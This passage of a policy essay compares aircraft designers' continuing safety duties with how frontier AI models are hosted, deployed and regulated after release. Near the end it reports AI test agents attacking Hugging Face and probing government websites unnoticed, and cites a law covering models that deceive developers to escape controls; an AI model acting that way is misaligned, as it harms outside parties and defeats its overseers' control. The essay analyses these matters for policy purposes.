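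In December 2018 the FAA used its risk method to estimate that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life if Boeing did not correct the design, according to an analysis that a committee of the US House of Representatives released a year later. If each accident killed a hundred people, the total would be 1,500 deaths, which is 500 times the guideline of three in the FAA's 2025 draft.

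The FAA nevertheless allowed the MAX to keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. This did not necessarily contradict the estimate, which covered decades of flying by a much larger fleet, because the agency expected the correction within months. But the decision depended on pilots recognising the fault quickly and following the new instructions. The Lion Air crew had failed to recognise it, and the crash had called into question the assumption that pilots could.

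On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first accident, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed following another false sensor reading. All 157 people aboard died. The crew had cut the electrical power to the tail, as the instructions required, but could not move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying. They then restored the power, and MCAS activated again. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the crash, when many other countries had already done so, and did not lift the order until November 2020.

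Before the first crash, the main failure was in communication, because Boeing had kept pilots and some FAA staff from understanding the system. After the crash, the FAA had an estimate that showed how serious the problem was, but it misjudged how much a page in the flight manual would reduce the risk.

### The RAF Nimrod and the design authority

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft developed from the Comet airliner, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It broke up before it could land, and all fourteen people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which the British government commissioned from the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably escaped during refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. Engineers had created the danger over several decades by adding equipment that used hot air and, later, the ability to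 refuel in flight.

The Nimrod had no type certificate holder in the civil sense. The Ministry of Defence owned and operated the aircraft and also regulated their safety. It depended for design knowledge on BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturer. BAE Systems was the Nimrod's *design authority*, the British term for a body that keeps the knowledge of a design and responsibility for its safety while others operate the aircraft. A military design authority's duties came largely from its contracts, rather than from aviation law as a civil holder's do, so the ministry had to decide what work it needed and pay for it.

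The nuclear industry also uses the term "design authority", but divides the duties differently. In 2003 the International Nuclear Safety Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, recommended that every organisation operating a nuclear plant have its own design authority. The plant's original designers could continue to look after particular systems, but the operator would keep overall responsibility for the design. This makes sense for a plant that may outlast the companies that designed it, provided the operator can employ people who understand the plant. The British military arrangement left more of that understanding with the manufacturer.

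The ministry also required a *safety case*, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the Nimrod was safe enough for its intended use. BAE Systems did most of the work between 2001 and 2005. A team at the ministry managed and finished the project, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the ministry's team had each relied on the others. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading the reports properly. The ministry's team gave too much of the task to someone without enough experience, and was reassured by the two companies' involvement. None of the three found the danger that the safety case was supposed to identify.

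They had also assumed that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for more than thirty years. That record was poor evidence about the risk of a rare fire, and a burst hot-air pipe on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have made them less confident. The crew landed safely, but the incident did not lead to a thorough examination of the danger from hot pipes near fuel.

BAE Systems and the ministry's team had therefore judged the hazard badly, and neither the independent adviser nor the ministry's own oversight had corrected them. In 2010 the government created the Military Aviation Authority to oversee military flying independently of the people who operated the aircraft. The armed forces also made named senior officers, called *duty holders*, personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command.

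## Modified aircraft and designs whose holder has gone

The Nimrod became dangerous because engineers kept adding to it. Over thirty years, an airliner may also get new seats, new radios, skin patches and perhaps a large cargo door, often from companies that had no part in designing it. In civil aviation, a company that gets approval for a major change takes on continuing duties for that change, while the type certificate holder stays responsible for the rest of the design.

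### Changes, repairs and replacement parts

European law divides design changes into minor and major. Under EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, a minor change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects its airworthiness, and every other change is major. A change is normally major if it alters a mandatory maintenance limit, affects a function whose failure could be catastrophic, or requires designers to reconsider much of the evidence behind the original approval. EASA gives the example of cutting a cargo door into the fuselage.

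The same test applies to repairs. EASA's *21.A.431A Scope* classes replacing a damaged part without any design work as maintenance, which needs no design approval. Operators may also use approved repairs from the manufacturer's manuals, but only for the purpose the manufacturer developed them for. A new repair needs its own approval. Anyone may apply for approval of a minor repair, but a company that designs a major one must normally hold a design organisation approval. Even after the aircraft returns to service, that company must report failures of the repair and propose corrections, as a type certificate holder would.

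People who design repairs often lack the manufacturer's original calculations, so EASA lets them start with a qualitative judgement of whether a repair is major and revise it later. But for critical engine parts, EASA normally accepts a repair only if the type certificate holder has been involved.

In the United States, a company can also obtain a *Parts Manufacturer Approval* to make and sell replacement parts for an aircraft that someone else designed. The FAA's *Continued Operational Safety* counts the holder of this approval as a design approval holder, which, like a type certificate holder, must report failures and supply instructions for continued airworthiness.

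### Converting a passenger jet into a freighter

Suppose a company with no connection to the manufacturer wants to turn old passenger jets into freighters. It will remove the seats, strengthen the floor and cut a door large enough for cargo pallets in the side of the fuselage. The company needs a supplemental type certificate to make such a major change to another company's design.

The company must first show that it is competent. For simpler changes, such as a new seating layout, EASA may accept a documented set of procedures instead of a full design organisation approval. But the guidance in EASA's *Regulation (EU) 2019/897* lists cargo doors and freighter conversions among the changes that should require the full approval.

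The company must also show that the change, and every area it affects, meets the safety standards. A cargo door affects an area well beyond the door itself, because the surrounding skin and frames have to carry the loads that the removed metal used to carry.

To calculate those loads, the company can produce all the evidence itself or arrange to use the original manufacturer's data. If it uses the manufacturer's data, EASA will issue the certificate only if the type certificate holder has no technical objection and agrees to collaborate on keeping the converted aircraft airworthy. Neither condition applies to a company that produces its own evidence.

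This prevents a manufacturer from blocking a conversion by refusing to share its data, but it also means the manufacturer has to promise help only to a company it is already helping. A company that works alone has no such promise to rely on when something cracks, even though it probably knows less about the original structure. A company that fine-tunes an AI model without the developer's training and test records would be in a similar position.

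Once it has the certificate, the conversion company has much the same duties for its change as a type certificate holder has for a whole design, including the duty to remain competent.

Under the British version of *Commission Regulation (EU) No 748/2012*, the company responsible for a conversion must give each known owner of a converted aircraft the resulting changes to the maintenance instructions, and make later revisions available to all known operators. If the conversion changes what pilots have to learn, EU rules require the company to supply that information too, although it may impose conditions to protect its intellectual property.

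The freighter's operator therefore works from two sets of instructions, the manufacturer's for most of the aircraft and the conversion company's for the changed parts. In Europe, only the holder of the relevant design approval may revise each set. If the manufacturer decides that airlines should inspect a fuselage frame more often, the conversion company must consider whether its instructions for the frames beside the door are still adequate.

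A supplemental type certificate also covers only the configurations that its holder examined, not existing variants that the holder left out or versions that the manufacturer certifies later. If another company has already added fuel tanks to an aircraft, for example, the freighter conversion may not be approved for that aircraft unless the conversion's designers took the tanks into account.

### Defects that come from the combination

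A sound change to a sound design can make an aircraft dangerous. For example, EASA warns designers about repairs near a static port, a small opening through which the aircraft's instruments measure air pressure. A strong repair there can still disturb the airflow enough to make the instruments give wrong readings.

Responsibility for such a defect can be hard to assign. Suppose a frame beside the new cargo door cracks after several years. The manufacturer may argue that the frame would have lasted if nobody had cut a hole next to it. The conversion company may reply that the door's loads were well within the strength the frame was supposed to have, and both companies could be right.

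European rules do not settle this argument in advance. The duty to report in EASA's *21.A.1 Scope* covers any dangerous failure "related to" a product or part that the holder's certificate covers, so it could easily apply to both companies. The British text of *Commission Regulation (EU) No 748/2012* requires holders of type certificates, supplemental type certificates and major repair approvals to propose a correction, but does not rank them. The authority presumably turns to the company whose part of the design has to change, or to both if it cannot yet tell which one that is.

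The airline does not have to wait for an answer. The authority can issue a directive without first establishing which company caused the deficiency.

Comparing converted and unconverted aircraft can help find the cause. Suppose that 40 aircraft in a fleet of 400 have the new door, and that the first three cracked frames are all on converted aircraft. If the conversion made no difference, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand. But owners tend to convert aircraft late in their lives, so the cracks may be due to age. Engineers would need to compare aircraft of similar ages and histories before concluding that the door caused the cracks.

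They can do this only if someone has the reports from both groups. An operator must report a dangerous condition to the company responsible for the design, but on a converted aircraft it may not be obvious which company that is. One crack might be reported to the manufacturer and the next to the conversion company, and each would see an isolated event. The authority should receive both reports, but its staff still have to notice that the reports describe the same fault, and the FAA's experience with the MD-11 bearings suggests they may miss this.

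The FAA's 2001 fuel tank rule, SFAR 88, avoided part of this problem by requiring both type certificate holders and holders of relevant supplemental certificates to review their designs. This seems better than waiting for a failure and then arguing over who should investigate. But it does not guarantee that anyone will examine the combination properly. Each company may check its own part and assume the other has covered the rest, much as the organisations reviewing the Nimrod did.

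### When a holder gives up its certificate

A holder can end its duties by surrendering its certificate. BAE Systems did this with the HS 748, an old turboprop airliner. It told EASA that it no longer produced the aircraft and that, as far as it knew, only a few were still flying.

The UK CAA invited comments for a month and received none, according to its *Notification of Intention to Surrender the Type Certificate for the HS 748* (2025). It then revoked the certificate, effective 1 July 2025. EASA (2025) held its own consultation and sent the notice to every member state of the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization. It also received no comments, and accepted the surrender on 8 July.

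Companies also surrender supplemental certificates, which account for most of the notices listed in the UK CAA's *Certification Notifications*. In May 2025, Cranfield Aerospace Solutions wanted to give up its certificate for installing a Honeywell navigation system in the Jetstream 4100, a small airliner. The UK CAA suspended the certificate for a month so that another company could ask to adopt it. None did, and the surrender went ahead. A month is a short time for an operator to find an engineering company willing to take responsibility for another company's design.

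For some light aircraft, if an American company cannot or will not seek European approval for its supplemental type certificate, someone else may apply to EASA to use the change on a single aircraft. The change must be basic, with a long history and no known safety problems. EASA requires the applicant to have the design data and accept the duties of a supplemental type certificate holder. The owner of a light aircraft could therefore become responsible for a design change that the American company developed.

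### Orphan aircraft

European regulators call an aircraft an *orphan* if nobody holds a valid type certificate for it. EASA says this can happen when the holder surrenders the certificate, ceases to exist, or no longer meets its obligations. A holder that loses its design organisation approval may no longer meet its obligations.

A design does not lose its certificate holder just because the holder is in financial trouble. Britten-Norman Aerospace, which builds the Islander, a small passenger aircraft, has entered administration, according to CAPA's *Britten-Norman Aerospace enters administration*. A company in administration still exists, and its administrators may be able to sell any certificates it holds to a competent buyer.

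An orphan aircraft cannot receive a normal certificate of airworthiness in Europe, because that requires a type certificate holder to take responsibility for continued oversight of the design. EASA used to issue a *specific airworthiness specification* for such designs, which allowed an aircraft to have a restricted certificate of airworthiness instead. It stopped because the EU's 2018 aviation law no longer recognised these specifications as design approvals, but those already issued remain valid.

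Owners of these older orphans may also exchange the restricted certificate for a *permit to fly*. EASA's *How to move an orphan aircraft from Restricted Certificate of Airworthiness (RCoA)* justifies this on the grounds that several types, most of them built in France, were already flying under both arrangements, and that the French authority's data showed no current safety risk from the change. FLYER's *EASA reconsiders policy on 'orphan' aircraft* names the Gardan Horizon, a French four-seater, and the Beagle Pup among the types affected. A good record for such light aircraft is little evidence that an airliner would be safe without a holder.

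Under EASA's published guidance, aircraft whose types have become orphans more recently lose their normal certificates, but the guidance is inconsistent about whether they may still fly. In an answer last updated in January 2024, EASA states that aircraft orphaned in future will not be allowed to operate. Its *Specific Airworthiness Specifications*, however, allows orphans to fly with a restricted certificate or a permit to fly if EASA has approved the design.

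Under neither version does EASA replace the missing designer, although it can approve a design or the conditions for a flight.

In the United States, a type certificate can outlast the company that held it, because it stays in force unless someone surrenders it or the FAA ends it. The FAA could still issue a directive if it found the aircraft unsafe, but it would have no holder to ask for the design change that section 21.99 requires. The owners would probably have to find another engineering company to develop a correction, or stop flying. The US approach is easier for owners than the European one, but a defect may go unnoticed for longer if no company is analysing reports from the fleet.

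### The end of support for the BAe ATP

No one objected when BAE gave up the HS 748 certificate, but its withdrawal of support for another turboprop, the ATP, led to a lawsuit. EnComm Aviation, a Kenyan airline, sued BAE for $160 million in the High Court in London on 31 March 2026, ch-aviation reported. EnComm says it had the last ATP fleet in the world. It used its eight freighters and two passenger versions to carry humanitarian aid in Africa.

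EnComm alleges that BAE moved to surrender the type certificate without adequate consultation, grounding the fleet and leaving the aircraft worth little more than scrap. The airline says it learned of the plan only when it asked BAE to confirm a public notice. It also claims that BAE had promised to support the type as long as one ATP remained in service. BAE declined to comment on the litigation.

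The withdrawal affected more than the airline. EnComm could not repay a $16 million loan that Sweden's export credit agency had underwritten. Its World Food Programme contract to fly aid to 12 places in Somalia was due to run until August 2026 but ended early, according to Arab News' *BAE Systems grounds planes vital for World Food Program aid delivery*.

The court will have to decide what BAE promised and whether it owed EnComm a duty of care. The regulators' handling of the HS 748 shows that a holder can ask to give up its certificate while aircraft are still flying, so an airline that needs support for the rest of an aircraft's life would be wise to have the manufacturer commit to it in their contract.

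## Who operates a frontier AI model

When BAE withdrew its support for the ATP, EnComm kept its aircraft but says it could no longer fly them. A company that builds a product on a frontier model may not even have a copy of the model, which often runs on the developer's computers. In that case, the product stops working if the developer closes the company's account. Another customer of the same developer may hold a complete copy of a model on a network that the developer cannot access.

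Unlike an aircraft, which has one operator at a time, an AI model can have several hosts and thousands of deployers on the same day. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model, in September 2026, it planned to offer the model in ChatGPT, through its own programming interface, and on Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### Five ways to supply a model

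An airline can take responsibility for an aircraft because it can check the aircraft's condition, have work done on it, and ground it. The corresponding abilities for a model are seeing how people use it, changing it, and stopping it. Who has these abilities depends mostly on who hosts the model.

In the *developer's own application*, one company does nearly everything. For example, OpenAI trains and runs the models behind ChatGPT and builds the scaffold around them. Users choose what to ask and what to do with the answers.

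Other companies can use the same models through the *developer's interface*, usually called an API, which lets their software send requests and receive answers. The developer still hosts the model, but the deployer writes the instructions and decides which tools and data to connect. If the bank with the leaking assistant used the model this way, the developer would receive any account records that the bank's software put into a request, but would not know whether the bank showed the answer to the right customer.

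On a *third-party cloud*, a company such as Microsoft or Amazon hosts the model, which puts the developer further from the users. How much the developer learns about the model's use depends on what the cloud company records, how long it keeps the records, and whether its contracts let it share them. Customers with confidential data have good reason to want records deleted quickly and not shared, but then nobody can use those records to work out why a model failed. Misuse may also be harder to notice if someone uses the same model through two hosts and each host sees only part of the activity, much as Boeing and the FAA each heard of only some of the MD-11's broken bearings.

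A customer that does secret work may want a *copy on its own closed systems*, with no connection to the developer. Or the developer may *publish the weights* for anyone to download, as OpenAI did with GPT-OSS-120B. One winning entry in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), a competition to build programs that play unfamiliar games, used this model in a scaffold the entrant had adapted from a template.

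| Arrangement | Who can see how the model is used | Who can change it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own application | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Developer's interface | The developer sees requests and answers; the deployer sees the whole product | The developer changes the model; the deployer changes the scaffold | The developer or the deployer |
| Third-party cloud | The deployer and, within its terms, the cloud company; the developer only if they share information | The developer supplies new versions and the cloud company installs them; the deployer changes the scaffold | The cloud company or the deployer; the developer only through its contract with the cloud company |
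| Copy on a customer's closed systems | The customer and its contractors | The developer can offer a replacement, but the customer decides whether to install it | The customer |
| Published weights | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone with a copy | Whoever runs the copy; nobody can stop them all |

The table shows the usual positions, but a contract can change them. For example, a developer that promises to delete a customer's requests immediately can see less than the table shows.

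### OpenAI and Cursor

A developer can stop a hosted model for reasons unrelated to any fault in the model. Cursor is a programming tool that offers models from several developers. SpaceX, which also owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, acquired it in August 2026.

On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. It wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because other Elon Musk companies had broken them. The contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided, but would not supply any new models during that period.

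Airbus has no comparable power over an airline whose new owner it distrusts. It can stop selling to the airline, but the airline can keep flying the aircraft it already has, and only a public authority can ground them. OpenAI did not have to show that anything was unsafe or persuade a regulator to act.

A developer that closes an account does not necessarily end the use it was worried about. Even after the cutoff, programmers could have continued to use supported OpenAI models inside Cursor with their own API keys, the codes that identify a customer's account, according to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). The model and much of the scaffold would have stayed the same, but OpenAI would have dealt with many separate customers instead of one.

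OpenAI did not carry out its plan to cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended that access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that also gave the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, access to Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, but the companies have published few details. OpenAI may have won better terms by threatening to cut off access, although both companies also had commercial reasons to settle.

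### Claude on the Pentagon's systems

At the other extreme, the developer cannot access the model at all. Since March 2025, the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used versions of Anthropic's Claude made for national security work. In a complaint filed in March 2026, Anthropic described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems.

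By then the department and Anthropic were in a public dispute. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not give up its restrictions on using it for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The department argued in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

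The courts therefore had to consider what a developer can do to a model after handing it over. In April Anthropic told a federal appeals court in Washington that it could not see the deployed models and had no "kill switch" for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in saying this because it was accused of being a potential saboteur, but the government did not dispute the point in a parallel case in California.

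According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic has provided the model to the department or its main contractor, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model. Anthropic also cannot see the department's prompts or the risk scores that a built-in monitor gives them, and the monitor cannot intervene. The restrictions at the centre of the dispute were therefore contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

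Anthropic cannot change the model without the customer's cooperation. It has to train a complete replacement, which the department and third-party cloud providers test before the department approves it for use. Anthropic neither conducts nor supervises these tests. A regulator can overrule an airline with a directive, but here the department both uses the model and approves it, much as with the RAF's Nimrod.

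The arrangement also affects how a developer learns of problems. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to correct it. If a copy of Claude ran on a customer's closed system, Anthropic would have to rely on the customer to report problems.

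The government's argument changed as the facts became clearer. In a declaration of 17 March, an under secretary called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the department's Claude. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates, and the government eventually settled on the argument that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. The judge answered that many suppliers of defence software could try the same thing, and ruled in August that the designation was unlawful.

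In September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another statute. The court accepted that Anthropic could not manipulate the model after deployment, but found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has challenged the decision.

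The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different statutes. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington majority also reasoned that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain the department's operations even if Anthropic never touched the deployed copy. A type certificate holder remains responsible after delivery for a similar reason, but the court used the point to justify excluding the supplier and did not consider whether the supplier should have continuing duties.

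The customer clearly had the power to stop the model. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked Claude as soon as the president gave his order. The defence department gave its components 180 days to remove it. Replacing a model in the systems that depend on it can take months, even though switching it off may take only a moment.

#### OpenAI's different arrangement

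A developer can stay involved when its model runs on a classified network. On 28 February 2026, the day after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department. Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates the safety measures around them and can update these itself. The measures include classifiers, programs that check for prohibited uses. OpenAI employees with security clearances also take part.

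OpenAI says this lets it verify that the department respects its limits, and that it could end the contract if the department broke the terms. Outsiders cannot easily check how much OpenAI's staff see on a classified system, but if the company's account is accurate, it has kept several abilities that Anthropic lacked. The department gives up some independence under this arrangement. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it, yet a supplier that runs the safety measures can presumably block some requests.

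### How the deployer changes what a model can do

Even when the developer hosts the model, the deployer's scaffold can greatly affect the model's abilities. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

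The standard scaffold lets a model carry forward notes that it saves. Astra's best score with this scaffold was 62.7%. The other scaffold uses context management designed by OpenAI, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. Astra's best score with that scaffold was 99.9%, and the test cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

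The two best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but this hardly affects the comparison. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 98.6% in the other. At the "low" setting the difference was much larger, with scores of 17.5% and 98.0%. Anyone who had tested the model only at the low setting in the standard scaffold would have thought it was bad at these games.

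OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, it reported that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its published score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support the general point.

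OpenAI designed the better settings and already used them in its own products, so the results were a surprise only to people who had tested the model without them. The experiments therefore do not show that customers regularly discover abilities unknown to the developer. A deployer could go further by adding tools. When ARC Prize put Astra in a third scaffold that let it run programs, Astra wrote software for particular games, including a maze solver and a program that predicted patrol movements. ARC Prize regards such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Additions do not always help, though. The prizewinning entry that used GPT-OSS-120B did best with its extra components switched off.

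A deployer may be able to change what a model can do substantially just by changing a setting or connecting a new tool, whereas an airline would normally need approval for a major design change to alter an aircraft's capabilities as much. The developer's safety tests are therefore most informative about the scaffolds in which it ran them, just as a supplemental type certificate covers only the configurations its holder examined. If a model causes harm in a scaffold that the developer never tried, investigators will need both the deployer's and the developer's records.

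### Wet leases and dry leases

These arrangements resemble aircraft leases, although this is an analogy and not a legal classification. Hosted access to a model is like a wet lease, which includes the crew, because the customer uses a system that someone else runs and can withdraw. A copy on a closed system is more like a dry lease, which covers only the aircraft. The defence department and its contractors run Claude without Anthropic, and the department decides what to use it for.

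A cloud company that hosts another developer's model is most like the airline that supplies the aircraft and crew in an ordinary wet lease, since that airline did not design the aircraft. When OpenAI hosts its own model, it is as if Airbus supplied an A380 with Airbus pilots. One company would then have the designer's duties and many of the operator's.

The wet-lease comparison fails because a host has less control over each use of a model than an airline has over each flight. An airline that supplies an aircraft and crew decides whether each flight goes, and its captain can refuse to take off. A host normally answers requests automatically, while the deployer chooses the task and gives the model its permissions. The American test of operational control would not settle who operates the model. If an AI assistant makes payments for a bank, the bank's software starts the task, the host's computers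 carry it out with tools the bank has connected, and either company can end it. Naming either company as the sole operator would make little sense. The host could reasonably be responsible for the running model, and the bank for letting it move money.

The manufacturer of an aircraft on a dry lease still receives reports about it, whereas Anthropic gets only the feedback that the department gives it. The developer of a closed copy therefore knows less than a manufacturer would, even if it still understands the design better than anyone else. A customer could also keep a duplicate of a model's weights at almost no cost, whereas a lessor gets its aircraft back when the lease ends.

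Publishing a model's weights is more like publishing an aircraft's drawings, together with a free machine for building it, than like either kind of lease. The developer may not know who has copies, and nobody has to return them. Nobody could list the affected copies as EASA listed the suspect A380s.

### When the developer's own agents cause harm

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved no customer who could share responsibility with the developer. On 11–13 July, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for download. Agents are models that use tools to carry out tasks, and OpenAI was testing how well these could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed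 US government websites.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI developed the model, deployed it and ran the test. The incident was more like an accident on a manufacturer's own test flight than a failure in an airline's service. Rules that applied only after a developer had supplied a model to someone else would not have covered it, even though it harmed an outside company.

OpenAI was also best placed to see what its agents were doing, but it did not recognise the attack in time. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI determined four days later that its agents were probably responsible. When one company controls every part of a system, it is easier to say who must answer for a failure, but the company still has to monitor what the system does as its operator.

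## What the law already requires of AI developers after release

Neither the European Union nor the United States regulates AI model developers the way Part 21 regulates Airbus. The nearest equivalent is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which imposes continuing duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The United States has no comparable federal statute, so most of the explicit duties there come from state laws.

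Under the AI Act, a model's *provider* is the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties to document it, and heavier duties if the model has *systemic risk*, meaning that it is capable enough to cause harm across the Union. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

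The Act states these duties briefly, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A provider that does not follow it must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both are aimed mainly at developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million.

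The table compares these laws with the nine duties of an aircraft's designer.

| Duty in aviation | EU, for models with systemic risk | California |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect and analyse reports of failures | Keep track of serious incidents (Article 55); monitor the model after release (Code) | No general duty |
| 2. Report dangerous failures | Without undue delay (Article 55); within 2 to 15 days (Code) | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
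| 3. Investigate the cause | Report possible corrective measures (Article 55) and the root cause (Code) | No general duty |
| 4. Design the correction and supply it | Reduce systemic risks (Article 55); take measures the Commission requests (Article 93) | No general duty |
| 5. Provide instructions and update them | Give information to companies that build on the model (Article 53) | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model |
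| 6. Re-examine designs in service | Update the safety report every six months for the most capable models (Code) | Review the safety framework every year |
| 7. Keep design records | Keep documentation current (Article 53), and for ten years (Code) | Keep anything cut from published documents for five years |
| 8. Run a safety management system | Adopt and follow a safety framework (Code) | Publish and follow a safety framework |
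| 9. Remain capable, and transfer only to a capable company | Provide adequate resources (Code); no rule on transfers | No general duty |

### Collecting reports

Providers that sign the Code agree to keep looking for evidence of systemic risk after release. They can collect feedback from users, pay outsiders to find flaws, and analyse usage records in ways that protect privacy. They also agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models.

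These methods work best when the developer hosts the model. Anthropic required customers of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. It admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this had "real costs" with customers. EASA advises aircraft designers to keep every safety report, but a developer can hardly keep every customer's confidential prompts indefinitely. If a fault becomes apparent only after two months, the most useful records may already have been deleted.

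### Reporting to an authority

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code sets a deadline for the first report according to the harm:

- **2 days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's weights.
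- **10 days** for a death.
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

While the incident remains unresolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks, and it files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), which should make companies less reluctant to file.

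The Code gives an AI provider ten days to report a death, which is long compared with the 72 hours a European aircraft designer has to report a condition that might cause one. Any difficulty in establishing that a chatbot's answers contributed to someone's death does not explain the longer deadline, because the ten days start only once the provider knows that its model was involved.

The AI Act also defines a serious incident as one that has led to harm, whereas EASA expects reports of defects that could cause harm. The Code covers near misses only in reports on serious incidents to which they seem connected. A provider could therefore see the same dangerous failure many times and have no incident to report because it had not yet caused harm.

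California's definition is narrower still. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen weights or from losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill more than 50 people. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 would be covered only if investigators found this kind of deception.

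California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This makes sense because a model can do harm before any customer has it.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred. As in aviation, a company can delay that determination by investigating slowly. Such delay matters more in AI than in aviation because California and New York have no detailed rule requiring developers to collect and analyse reports from use.

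### Correcting defects

Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. A weakness that made the bank's assistant reveal customers' details would be serious for the bank, and perhaps for hundreds of other companies using the same model, but it would probably not be a systemic risk. The AI Act has no general equivalent of the American rule that requires a certificate holder to design a correction after the FAA finds an aircraft unsafe.

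The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, contains a narrow exception. It prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider whose system could foreseeably be made to produce such material must have reasonable safeguards and correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

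What counts as reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system. A company that runs the system on its own website can follow up each report and change the safeguards, while one that has published the weights may be able to do much less. Matching the duty to the company's control is sensible, but it may leave published copies uncorrected.

In the United States, negligence law may add to the explicit duties. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal weight because courts ask what a reasonable company would have done. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugs had none, but the court still found the owner negligent because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A developer that ignored a cheap, well-known safeguard might lose a case for the same reason. But negligence law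 applies only after someone is harmed and sues, and a judgment against a developer does not correct every copy of its model.

### The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model

An airworthiness directive binds whoever operates the aircraft. The Commission's closest power over AI models binds only the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate":

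1. Measures to comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation and, for providers outside the EU, a representative inside it.
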